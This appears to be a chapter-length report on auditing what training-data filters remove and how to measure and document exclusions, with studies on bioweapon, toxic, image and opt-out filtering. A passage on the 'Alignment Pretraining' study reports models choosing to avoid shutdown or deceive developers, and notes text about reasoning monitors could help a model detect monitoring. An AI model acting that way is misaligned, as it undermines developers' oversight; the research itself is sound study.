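In their June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues tested the same word list on individual sentences from the same crawl. They also tested three other training filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

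| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
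| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.6% to 4.2% in the earlier experiment, because the two studies divide by different totals. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The word list therefore flagged 76.8% of the sentences in that group that mention transgender people, not 76.8% of everything written about them.

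The published flag rates may not mean that the word list removes transgender mentions more often. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people. The filters flag 50 of the transgender sentences, 38 of them because of the word list, and 100 of the cisgender sentences, 48 of them because of the word list. The list then accounts for 76% of the flagged transgender sentences and 48% of the flagged cisgender ones, similar to the published rates, yet it removed 3.8% of all the transgender sentences and 4.8% of all the cisgender ones.

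The published numbers also don't quite fit the stated method. If each sentence was flagged by at least one filter, as the method says, the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100% in each group, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. Until someone publishes the counts, the figures are best treated as a reason to measure removal rates properly. The earlier experiment, which counted all mentions, independently supports the finding about women, but there is no such check on the transgender gap.

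### How many sentences are behind the Central American figures

The audit does not give the number of sentences that mention Central America. All 17 world regions together have 9,975. Central America must have at least 458, the smallest total that can produce all seven of its published rates, because a rounded rate such as 0.4% must come from a whole number of sentences. That is enough for a margin of error of a few percentage points if the sentences are independent.

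They may not be. A word list about sex that flags 99.3% of the sentences about a region has probably met a few pornographic sites that repeat the same phrases. Sentences from one page tend to get the same verdict, so each adds little new information. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the average number of sentences per document and ρ measures how alike the verdicts within a document are, from 0 to 1. If the 458 sentences came from 20 documents and ρ were 0.9, they would be worth about 22 independent sentences. The 20 and the 0.9 are invented, but the confidence intervals that Stranisci and colleagues used for flag rates ignore this problem altogether. An auditor should count documents and websites as well as sentences, and read some of them before drawing conclusions about a region.

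### Would people have kept the sentences?

Stranisci and colleagues had annotators review 500 of the audit's sentences and found that they would keep 88.5% of the text flagged by filters. For text flagged by guardrails, the figure was 91.3%. This review comes closer to measuring false removals, but several choices in the study make the percentages hard to generalise.

The annotators were two linguistics students on an internship. The researchers asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, not to judge whether it met the filter's stated ground for removal, so an annotator could agree that a sentence was obscene and still vote to keep it. The researchers also oversampled sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. This helps in studying disputes, but disputed sentences are not typical of what a filter removes.

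The annotators gave the same answer on 85% of sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. With P_o at 0.85 and κ at 0.46, P_e must be about 0.72. Chance agreement is that high because both students usually chose to keep.

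The study doesn't report how it counted split votes. These numbers imply that both students would have kept about 76% of the sentences, both would have removed about 9%, and they would have split on the other 15%. Retention rates near 90% therefore suggest that a split vote counted as a vote to keep. If it had counted as a vote to remove, the rates would probably have been nearer 75%. Most of the flagged sentences would still have survived, so the main finding holds up reasonably well for this sample.

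A bigger problem is that the students saw sentences, while filters such as C4's remove whole pages. One of the sentences advertises call girls in Hyderabad as professional and attractive. It contains nothing explicit, but the page around it might. Reviewers may also make the opposite error and reject a long, useful page because of one bad sentence. An audit should show reviewers the same unit of text that the filter removes.

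### Practice problems mistaken for test questions

False removals are also common when a filter doesn't involve anyone's identity or taste, such as when developers remove benchmark questions from training data. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) tested this kind of filtering on six benchmarks and 16 collections of mathematics problems containing about 1.67 million items.

Xin compared progressively broader rules for removing problems that resemble benchmark questions. The narrowest removes near-exact copies. Another also removes problems that share a lot of wording with a benchmark question. Broader rules also represent the meaning of each problem as a list of numbers, as CLIP filters do, and remove any problem whose meaning is close enough to that of a benchmark question. A separate policy removes near-exact copies and has a language model judge many of the doubtful pairs.

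| Policy | Items removed | Precision | Recall | False removals in the item sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact copies | 82 | 100% | 7% | None removed |
| Plus shared wording | 1,021 | 70% | 30% | 1 of 4 |
| Plus similarity of at least 0.90 | 2,720 | 67% | 88% | 3 of 7 |
| Plus similarity of at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 16% | 99% | 52 of 59 |
| Language model judges doubtful pairs | 1,314 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 6 |

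The precision and recall figures come from pairs of problems in a held-out test set, and recall covers only the matches that the initial search found. At the loosest threshold, most of the sampled problems that the filter removed were different from the benchmark problems they matched. Many mathematics problems reuse a template, so the filter could remove the schoolteacher's question about two trains because a benchmark has the same question with different speeds.

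Xin's procedure is a good model for other audits. Two reviewers labelled each pair without seeing the similarity scores or each other's answers, and they could choose "uncertain". Before labelling began, Xin set a target of 90% precision, with uncertain cases counted as errors. None of the similarity thresholds met it. For the sample of 80 individual items, the reviewers checked every possible match, because an item that does not appear to copy one benchmark question may be a copy of another.

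The language model made no errors in the five removals that were resolved, with a sixth left unresolved, but a policy that got one removal in three wrong would still show no errors in five about 13% of the time. The 52 of 59 figure comes from five items per collection, so it doesn't give the error rate for all 16,067 removals.

Even here, Xin had to decide what counts as contamination, and counted the removal of a problem with changed numbers as a false removal. A developer who worries that models memorise templates could reasonably call the same removal correct.

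### When reviewers disagree

If reviewers disagree because one of them overlooked something, another reviewer can settle it. In Xin's main sample, the reviewers disagreed on 63 of 594 pairs, and a third pass resolved all of them. If they disagree because they understood the ground for exclusion differently, the team should rewrite it with examples and judge the sample again.

Sometimes people understand the reason for an exclusion and still disagree about what is offensive. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language, all with some training in linguistics, to judge texts from C4. They agreed well on whether a text contained features of the language, with a kappa of 0.75. Kappa was only 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate for a model to generate, and slightly below zero, no better than chance, on whether it reinforced stereotypes. When two reviewers disagree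 on such questions, a third vote would produce a majority but would not make the answer any more certain.

When reviewers disagree about whether removals were correct, the audit should report a range. Suppose reviewers check 1,070 removed documents. They all agree that 560 were false removals and 430 were correct, but they split on the other 80. The false-removal rate is then between 52% and 60%, before adding the margin of error. If the decision to keep the filter depends on where the true rate falls in that range, the team should say so and explain whether it leaned toward the low or high end.

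A low kappa can also come from a lopsided sample. If two reviewers agree on 92% of the kept pages and each approves 95% of them, their kappa is only 0.16. With the same agreement on an evenly divided sample, it would be 0.84. James recommends choosing a measure that suits the data and reporting its confidence interval, and describes Gwet's AC1 as more stable for lopsided samples. AC1 would be about 0.91 in the first case. Publishing the raw counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

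High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. James notes that reviewers with similar backgrounds may share a bias, and that tight deadlines can raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgments. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two experiments led by Maarten Sap in which ratings varied with what reviewers knew or believed. In one, people who were told the likely dialect of a tweet were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In the other, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

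An audit of offensive language should give reviewers the context an ordinary reader would have, including the likely dialect, and some of the reviewers should be people who use that dialect. The audit should also report their answers separately, because otherwise two outsiders who agree can outvote the only reviewer who knows what the text means.

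## Measuring what an exclusion does to the model

An audit can show that half of a filter's removals were mistakes without showing whether those mistakes made the model worse. The wrongly removed pages may have repeated information found in thousands of remaining pages, or they may have contained the only good explanation of something. Finding out requires training one model with the excluded text and another without it, then comparing the two.

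### The basic experiment

Both models should have the same design and settings and train on the same number of tokens. If a filter removes 9% of the tokens and the developer doesn't make up the difference, the filtered model gets 9% less training, which alone could make it worse. O'Brien and colleagues, whose biology word list produced the 44% precision figure, trained their filtered models on some of the surviving documents twice. Other teams draw replacements from a larger pool. Either way, the result depends partly on what replaced the removed text.

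The comparison should cover the knowledge the filter was meant to remove, general ability, behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and how the model treats different groups. Developers easily skip the last one. For example, FineWeb-Edu's poor results on African American English became known only because someone tested for them.

Two models can also differ by luck, since training starts from random numbers and shuffles the data. If scores vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the developer trains k models of each kind, the 95% margin on the difference between the averages is

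1.96 × σ × √(2/k).

With a σ of one point, a single pair of models gives a margin of 2.8 points, and five of each give 1.2.

Few people can afford to train five models of each kind. Training one 6.9-billion-parameter model took O'Brien and colleagues about 15,600 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, or five days on 128 chips, and a $476,000 computing contract covered their training runs. Running the filter added less than 1% to the computation. O'Brien calls the study one of a handful outside the leading companies to train language models from scratch.

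Using smaller models reduces the computation needed to measure an exclusion's effect. Training computation is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Developers usually increase both together, so a model a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the computation. How well a small model predicts a given kind of text can still be measured, usually by its loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss responds to a change in the data even when a model is too weak to answer questions.

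Small models can be too weak for exam questions to show what an exclusion did. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text, but their models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters, even the unfiltered ones, did too badly on medical exams to show whether filtering had worked. When a filter seems to have no effect on a small model's score on a hard benchmark, the model may have been unable to answer the questions even without the filter. Small models also can't carry out long tasks with tools, so testing them reveals little about how a filter changes behaviour in such tasks.

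It is also unclear whether exclusions become more or less effective as models grow. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models may learn dangerous abilities from the few documents a filter misses, while Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. A developer who relies on small models to measure an exclusion's effect should train several sizes and report the trend.

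### Removing text about weapons

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion, had a higher share of scientific papers and instructions. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from the word list, about 8% of the main corpus. The milder filter removed the same documents from the main corpus, but in the final stage a classifier could restore flagged documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

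| Test | No filter | Stricter filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biothreat questions, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

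Random guessing scores 25% on the biothreat questions. The stricter filter reduced the model's score to that level when the researchers hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. With the options shown, the filtered models still did better than chance. Multiple-choice tests often give answers away. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The strictly filtered model scored 49% on the dropped questions, so including them would have made the filter look weaker than it was.

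The lower half of the table supports the finding that the model kept its general ability, but it also shows how noisy these comparisons are. There is no obvious reason why removing virology would make a model seven points better at LAMBADA, a test of finishing passages of prose. Another table in the paper lists what appears to be the same unfiltered model at 51.9% on that test, which would shrink the gain to about two points. The 1.7-point drop on MMLU under the stricter filter could also be noise, or it could reflect lost biology knowledge.

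These benchmarks also could not have revealed every loss. The milder filter still removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a forum thread about protecting software from reverse engineering, and none of the six tests would show whether the model knew less about any of them.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the tests of harmless ability. The researchers call this a 33% reduction, measured against guessing:

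1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter achieved a 42% reduction with the options shown. Readers also need the raw scores, because Chen and colleagues' 33% reduction amounts to only 2.9 points, from a model that had little of the knowledge being tested to begin with. They give each score a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

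The classifier that did best on labelled examples, with an F1 score of 96%, was a large model that followed a written description of harmful content. But when the team added it as a second filtering step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. The labelled examples were AI-written answers to test questions, and real web pages probably look quite different. A classifier's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the data the classifier keeps.

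### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring subject that the model was supposed to keep. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. In one version of token filtering, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

One study compared the two approaches on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both did the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering did less damage to biology. On the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scores on two medical exams fell to about chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

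Their headline result is a "compute slowdown", which is

C / C₀,

where C is the computation spent on the filtered model and C₀ is the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The 7,000 needs some caution. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so the figure probably relies on extending a fitted line well below the smallest model. It also describes prediction of medical text, and a model that predicts 7,000 times less efficiently doesn't give advice that is 7,000 times worse. The advantage over document filtering is better supported, since it also appeared when the models answered health questions in their own words.

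Token filtering would help authors whose pages contain one offending passage, because the rest of the page would stay in the data. It would also create far more decisions to record.

Shilov and colleagues left the unwanted text in the training data but reserved part of the model's parameters for its subject. They steered what the model learned from labelled examples into those parameters, then set them to zero after training. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology for a given level of general ability than filtering out either biology alone or biology together with medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. In a separate test with a smaller model, it also worked better than filtering when some of the unwanted text was unlabelled. An author whose page was treated this way would still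 find it in the corpus, even though the finished model had lost much of what it learned from the page.

### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A company that removes hazardous papers from training and then connects the model to a search tool therefore undoes much of the effect of removing them, unless retrieval rules also control which sources the tool can reach.

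The test was easy, because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract in hand. It shows that a filtered model can find an answer on a page, but not that the model could plan an experiment from ten papers in a field missing from its training data. The same doubt applies to exclusions of harmless material. Retrieval might bring a user the schoolteacher's algebra page that the training filter dropped, but a model trained on very little algebra might still explain the page badly.

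The team also tried circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material and is applied after training. Models with this protection resisted answering even when given the abstract. But when circuit breaking was the only protection, further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same training did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Filtering also held up well against 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the hazardous material itself. No combination of defences worked when a model had that training and was also given an abstract.

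Dependence on the prompt can be useful. The researchers suggest that a company could give trusted users, such as vaccine scientists, access to a database that it withholds from everyone else. Combining a training exclusion with controlled retrieval would affect fewer legitimate users than the exclusion alone.

### Toxic text and unsafe images

Filtering has a more mixed record at changing a model's behaviour than at removing knowledge. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Filtering out toxic text made the models less likely to produce it, but also worse at recognising it and at some other tasks. Removing the least toxic text improved recognition. A company training a model to moderate a forum may therefore need some of the text that a company building a children's tutor would remove.

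In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on data containing increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. The models became more toxic by default, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to steer them away from toxic output by adjusting their internal activity as they wrote. With steering, a model trained on around 10% 4chan text was less toxic than one trained on none. This is a reason to test the finished system as well as the raw model, though including such text helps only developers who apply this kind of steering.

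*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026) compares models of 1.7 billion parameters. One trained only on text rated safe. The others also received refusal examples and harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, starting at different points in training. Under ordinary sampling, and before any later safety training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful requests. It also scored 6.0% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 12.7% for the model that received the rewritten pages from the start. None of the models trained on the original harmful pages, so the study compares deletion with rewriting and doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

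O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the conflict with their own results. They suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no precise knowledge. They add that a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

Results for image generators fit this account only partly. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections that differed in their share of unsafe images and, in some cases, in size. They generated 10,000 images from each model, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content. At the full size of about eight million images, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe when none of the training images were, 20.6% when 1.2% of them were (the collection's natural level), and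 26.4% when 9.6% were. A second set of runs reproduced the main results within 0.4 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the collection, 26.2% of outputs were unsafe when the collection held one million images and 20.6% when it held eight million. Developers should therefore report what share of the remaining data is unsafe, as well as the number of items removed.

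Unsafe output was 20.6% when 1.2% of the data was unsafe, and still 13.6% after removing every image that any of four safety classifiers flagged. The paper describes the first result as a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because most of the unsafe output remained when the unsafe share was zero. With ordinary prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, so most users would never notice the filter working.

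Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality, but their quality measures don't cover who appears in the pictures. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations*, published by OpenAI in 2022, reports that after OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, the model produced more images of men and fewer of women than a model trained on the unfiltered data. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased.

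It corrected the skew by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In principle, the weight of an image x is

w(x) = p_unfiltered(x) / p_filtered(x),

the probability of finding such an image in the original data divided by its probability in the filtered data. If 86% of the captions with "woman" and 94% of those with "man" survive, then weighting the first group about 9% more heavily than the second restores the original balance between them. The developer can keep the safety filter and still repair a side effect, provided that someone has measured it. Weighting can't bring back a kind of image that the filter removed entirely.

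### Text about AI itself

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on people and research papers on how models might deceive their developers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this text makes a model behave worse. They used a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the main training data, to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000 from *2001*. Other versions of the data kept all the original text and added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

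The researchers then gave each 6.9-billion-parameter model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which a model picked the action they considered misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers.

| Training data | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
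| AI text removed | 31 | 22 |
| Accounts of badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Removing the text helped, which seems to conflict with the idea that filtering works only on knowledge. Adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The added documents, about 2,800 for each article scenario, described similar situations, so the 9% could partly reflect training on those situations. But the improvement was just as large on the textbook scenarios, for which no documents were written.

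The team trained each version only once, so its error bars reflect variation in question wording, not between training runs. The test also measured choices between two written options, which are very different from actions. After further training as a chat assistant, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, reversing their earlier order. A developer who tested only the raw model would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the product.

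Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples were added throughout training, and to 47% when they were added only near the end. Removing AI text lowered the average by about one point. The runs weren't repeated, so some of these differences may be noise.

Scoring a test of a model's character requires a judgment about what an AI should be like, whereas a biology test has right answers. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can follow its developers' specification or preserve its own values, and following the specification counts as aligned. Many people would agree with that scoring, but it is still a decision about how much an AI should defer to its makers. An AI company also has an interest in what its models read about AI. A blocklist broad enough to catch general discussion of AI could easily remove journalism about the company's own failures.

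For these reasons, a developer who wants to remove such text should first show that adding text doesn't achieve the same result. Later work seems to be moving toward adding text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, lists several recent studies that add explanations of good behaviour or safety judgments to the training text. Removal may still be justified for narrower material. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect monitoring.

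### What honouring opt-outs costs

An exclusion's effect on the model matters to the model's users and to a developer deciding whether to pay for a licence, though publishers don't need to prove that their work is harmful or useless before asking developers to leave it out. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) measures the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between models trained with and without material that site owners had asked crawlers not to collect.

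The performance gap was close to zero for general knowledge in tests with 1.5-billion-parameter models and the opt-outs in force in January 2025. A model can still learn a fact that many sites repeat when some of those sites are excluded. Performance fell in specialised areas such as biomedicine when the researchers excluded major publishers. A near-zero gap is weaker evidence for much larger models, which can learn rare facts that a small model would miss even with the excluded sites in its training data. More sites may also have opted out since January 2025, so the test needs repeating from time to time.

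### A small removal with a published cost

Removals can also happen after other people have trained on the data. Eikos is a public collection of about 25,000 training examples. On September 27, 2026, its author withdrew 1,994 rows about sentiment in financial news. The underlying documents were test items in another benchmark, and the author asked people to exclude them from future training. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several models that had already been trained on the older version at PayPal. The team retrained one, with two billion parameters, on the corrected collection and published the results.

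After the removal, the model's score on a closely related task, judging the sentiment of financial text, fell from 71.7% to 48.7%. Its scores on two other financial tasks did not change significantly, and its score on a difficult general test rose by 11.7 points. Someone who looked only at the general test would have concluded that the removal improved the model.

Besides the data, the two runs differed in software version, batch shape, context limit and part of the training objective, so the 23-point difference does not cleanly measure the effect of the rows. The task has only 300 questions, which adds several points of sampling error. Weng and colleagues conclude that their financial results "very probably depend on the retracted rows", which seems right given how closely the rows match the task. They searched five of their own test suites for exact copies of the withdrawn documents and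 found none, so the model probably lost a skill rather than memorised answers.

The withdrawal was still justified, since the rows came from test items. But people who rely on the model for financial text now know they need a replacement source, because a downstream user retrained a model and reported a poor result.

### What an impact note should report

A developer should write a short impact note for any exclusion large or disputed enough to justify an experiment. It should cover:

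1. **The comparison.** The size of the models, the number of tokens, what replaced the removed text, how many times the developer trained each version, and anything else that differed between the runs.
2. **The intended effect.** Raw scores with and without the excluded text, next to the score for guessing. A percentage reduction alone is not enough.
3. **Neighbouring subjects.** Scores on the harmless material closest to the target, such as general biology for a bioweapons filter.
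4. **General ability.** Each benchmark separately, since an average can hide a 23-point loss.
5. **Behaviour.** Results for both ordinary and hostile prompts, before and after the further training that turns a raw model into a product.
6. **Groups.** How well the model predicts text by the people whose pages the filter removes most often, in their own language or dialect, and who appears in its images.
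7. **Workarounds.** Whether the effect survives when a user supplies the missing text or trains the model further.
8. **Alternatives.** What happened with a milder threshold, with masking or rewriting, or with adding text.
9. **Gaps.** Which of these the developer did not measure.

Nobody can run this experiment for each of a hundred filtering rules. A reasonable compromise is to test the largest and most disputed rules separately and the rest together, using small models where their results would be informative. Untested rules should be listed in the note as "not measured" rather than "no effect".

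The experiment is also nearly useless for measuring the effect of excluding a single page. Restoring one page of algebra to a corpus of billions will not change any benchmark score, and neither will restoring almost any other page. A developer who rejected the teacher's complaint for that reason could reject almost any complaint about a single page.

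## Writing a record of what was excluded and why

The schoolteacher would do better to challenge the rule that removed the algebra page than to argue about that page alone, because a rule that removes a third of all good algebra pages might measurably affect a model. To do that, the teacher needs to know what the rule was, why the developer adopted it and what else it removed. An exclusion record is a dated account of these things, and of who approved the rule and how they tested it.

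Several formats for documenting datasets already exist, and a developer would reasonably prefer to use one. Their designers mainly wanted to help people decide whether a dataset suits their purpose, so most of the questions are about what the dataset contains.

### What the existing formats ask

The best known is the datasheet, a questionnaire for a dataset's makers. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it performs. One question asks about preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, and lists "removal of instances" as one of six examples. Follow-up questions ask whether the makers saved the raw data and whether the software they used is available. But a question about information missing from individual items excludes "intentionally removed information", and no question asks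 how many items the makers removed.

The datasheet for *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset for testing how well models understand ethics, covers exclusions in one sentence. The makers corrected typing errors and removed items on which evaluators were split. They don't say there how many items they removed, although users would arguably most want to know about the moral questions that divide people. They do offer the raw data on request. The datasheet for *UHR-Micro* (2026), a test that uses satellite images, is more specific. It lists the exclusions as corrupted images, incomplete annotations, ambiguous targets and samples whose answers the makers could not verify.

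Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, so it would be unfair to criticize the format for lacking a dated history of every filter.

Data statements are a similar format for language datasets. The first version, quoted in the online guide *Natural Language Processing*, covered which texts "were included" and what the makers wanted from them. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, divide the current, third version into 17 elements, including the reasons for selecting the data, the people who produced the language, preprocessing, limitations and maintenance. None is specifically for removed material, but the 2024 guide has a useful rule that makers should state explicitly when information is unknown or unavailable.

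*Data Cards* (2022) presents a template with headings such as purpose, suitable and unsuitable uses, and access. The full template also has a field for exclusion criteria, so it addresses exclusions more directly than most templates. But a dataset's maker could fill that field with "low-quality pages" and give no numbers.

Unlike these formats, Croissant can be read by software. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), now at version 1.1, requires a dataset's name, description, licence, creator, publication date and list of files. For versioned datasets, it strongly recommends giving each file a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* extends Croissant with a separate responsible-AI vocabulary, including free-text fields for preprocessing and limitations.

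Croissant is also widely used, which makes it a good place to attach an exclusion record. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, now requires the extension's information with every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track. The Open Data Institute (ODI) reports that more than 800,000 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face have Croissant descriptions. A developer could list the exclusion record as one more file, with its own checksum, without waiting for a change to the format.

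The remaining formats mainly track where data came from. W3C PROV, a 2013 web standard that Croissant's provenance features build on, describes any process in terms of entities, activities and agents, such as a corpus, a filtering run and the engineer who ran it. It can therefore represent a removal if users choose to record it. The provenance standards of the Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, cover details such as a dataset's source, issuer, dates and permitted uses. A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. SPDX, a common format for these lists, has a dataset profile with a free-text field for preprocessing.

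In the table, "yes" means the format has a field specifically about removed data, "partly" means a broader field could hold this information, and "no" means the format has no obvious place for it.

| Format | Rule | Reason | Person responsible | Amount removed | Sample | Tested effects | Date | Route for challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
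| Data statements, version 3 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Data Cards | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Croissant 1.1 with extension | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Data and Trust Alliance | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| SPDX dataset profile | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
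| W3C PROV | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |

These formats mostly describe what is in a dataset and largely ignore what its makers left out, though Datasheets and Data Cards are partial exceptions. A maker could fill in any of the seven truthfully without revealing how often a filter was wrong. "Partly" is generous in the last column, where it usually means a contact address from which no one has to reply.

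### Withdrawing a whole dataset

Work on withdrawing entire datasets, the largest kind of exclusion, offers a better model for challenges. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) studied six datasets that their makers had fully or partly withdrawn. Three had disappeared from their websites without explanation. One was MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face images that Microsoft deleted in 2019 after an investigation found that it included private individuals as well as celebrities. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that the "research challenge is over".

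People kept using the images after the deletion. Someone uploaded a copy to a file-sharing site less than two months later, and researchers went on to use the underlying data hundreds of times in published papers. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) likewise reports that withdrawn datasets often stay in use, even in peer-reviewed work. Luccioni and colleagues think most of these researchers act in good faith and don't know about the withdrawal. Among the makers of the six datasets, only those of Tiny Images publicly asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

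Luccioni and colleagues propose a six-part report for each withdrawn dataset, covering the reasons for the withdrawal, a plan for carrying it out and limiting the harm, an appeal mechanism, a timeline, rules for later access, and a check by conferences that new papers don't use the data. In their invented example, a laboratory withdraws a dataset of faces called FaceFeels. Users have 30 days to appeal, and the laboratory must decide within 15 days of receiving an appeal. It keeps one copy for researchers who audit systems trained on the data.

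This framework includes an appeal route, which the seven formats lack, but in the example it is for researchers who want to keep using the dataset. A filter needs an appeal route for the people whose work it removed.

The notice of withdrawal also has to reach people who already have copies. *Benchmark Data Repositories* recommends keeping it on a page tied to the dataset's DOI, the kind of permanent identifier journal articles have. Luccioni and colleagues cite research finding that only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a DOI. Some makers are also working on other projects by the time anyone finds a problem, so *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups publish their own lists of withdrawn benchmarks. An exclusion record needs a permanent identifier too, so that if a developer later finds that a filter was faulty,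 everyone who trained on the filtered corpus can find the correction.

### An exclusion record, filled in

The rule in this record is invented, as are the numbers, but it resembles the rule that removed pages with formulas from Meituan's corpus.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent name, with the version of the rule and of its code | letters-07, version 2, code version 9f3c1e |
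| Rule | The exact test and threshold | Remove an English page if letters make up less than 70% of its characters, not counting spaces |
| Ground | The reason, in words that a reviewer can apply to a page | Quality: the page is mostly garbled text or codes that a reader could not follow |
| Origin | Where the rule came from and what else the team tried | Adapted from another team's filter; also tried 60% and 80% |
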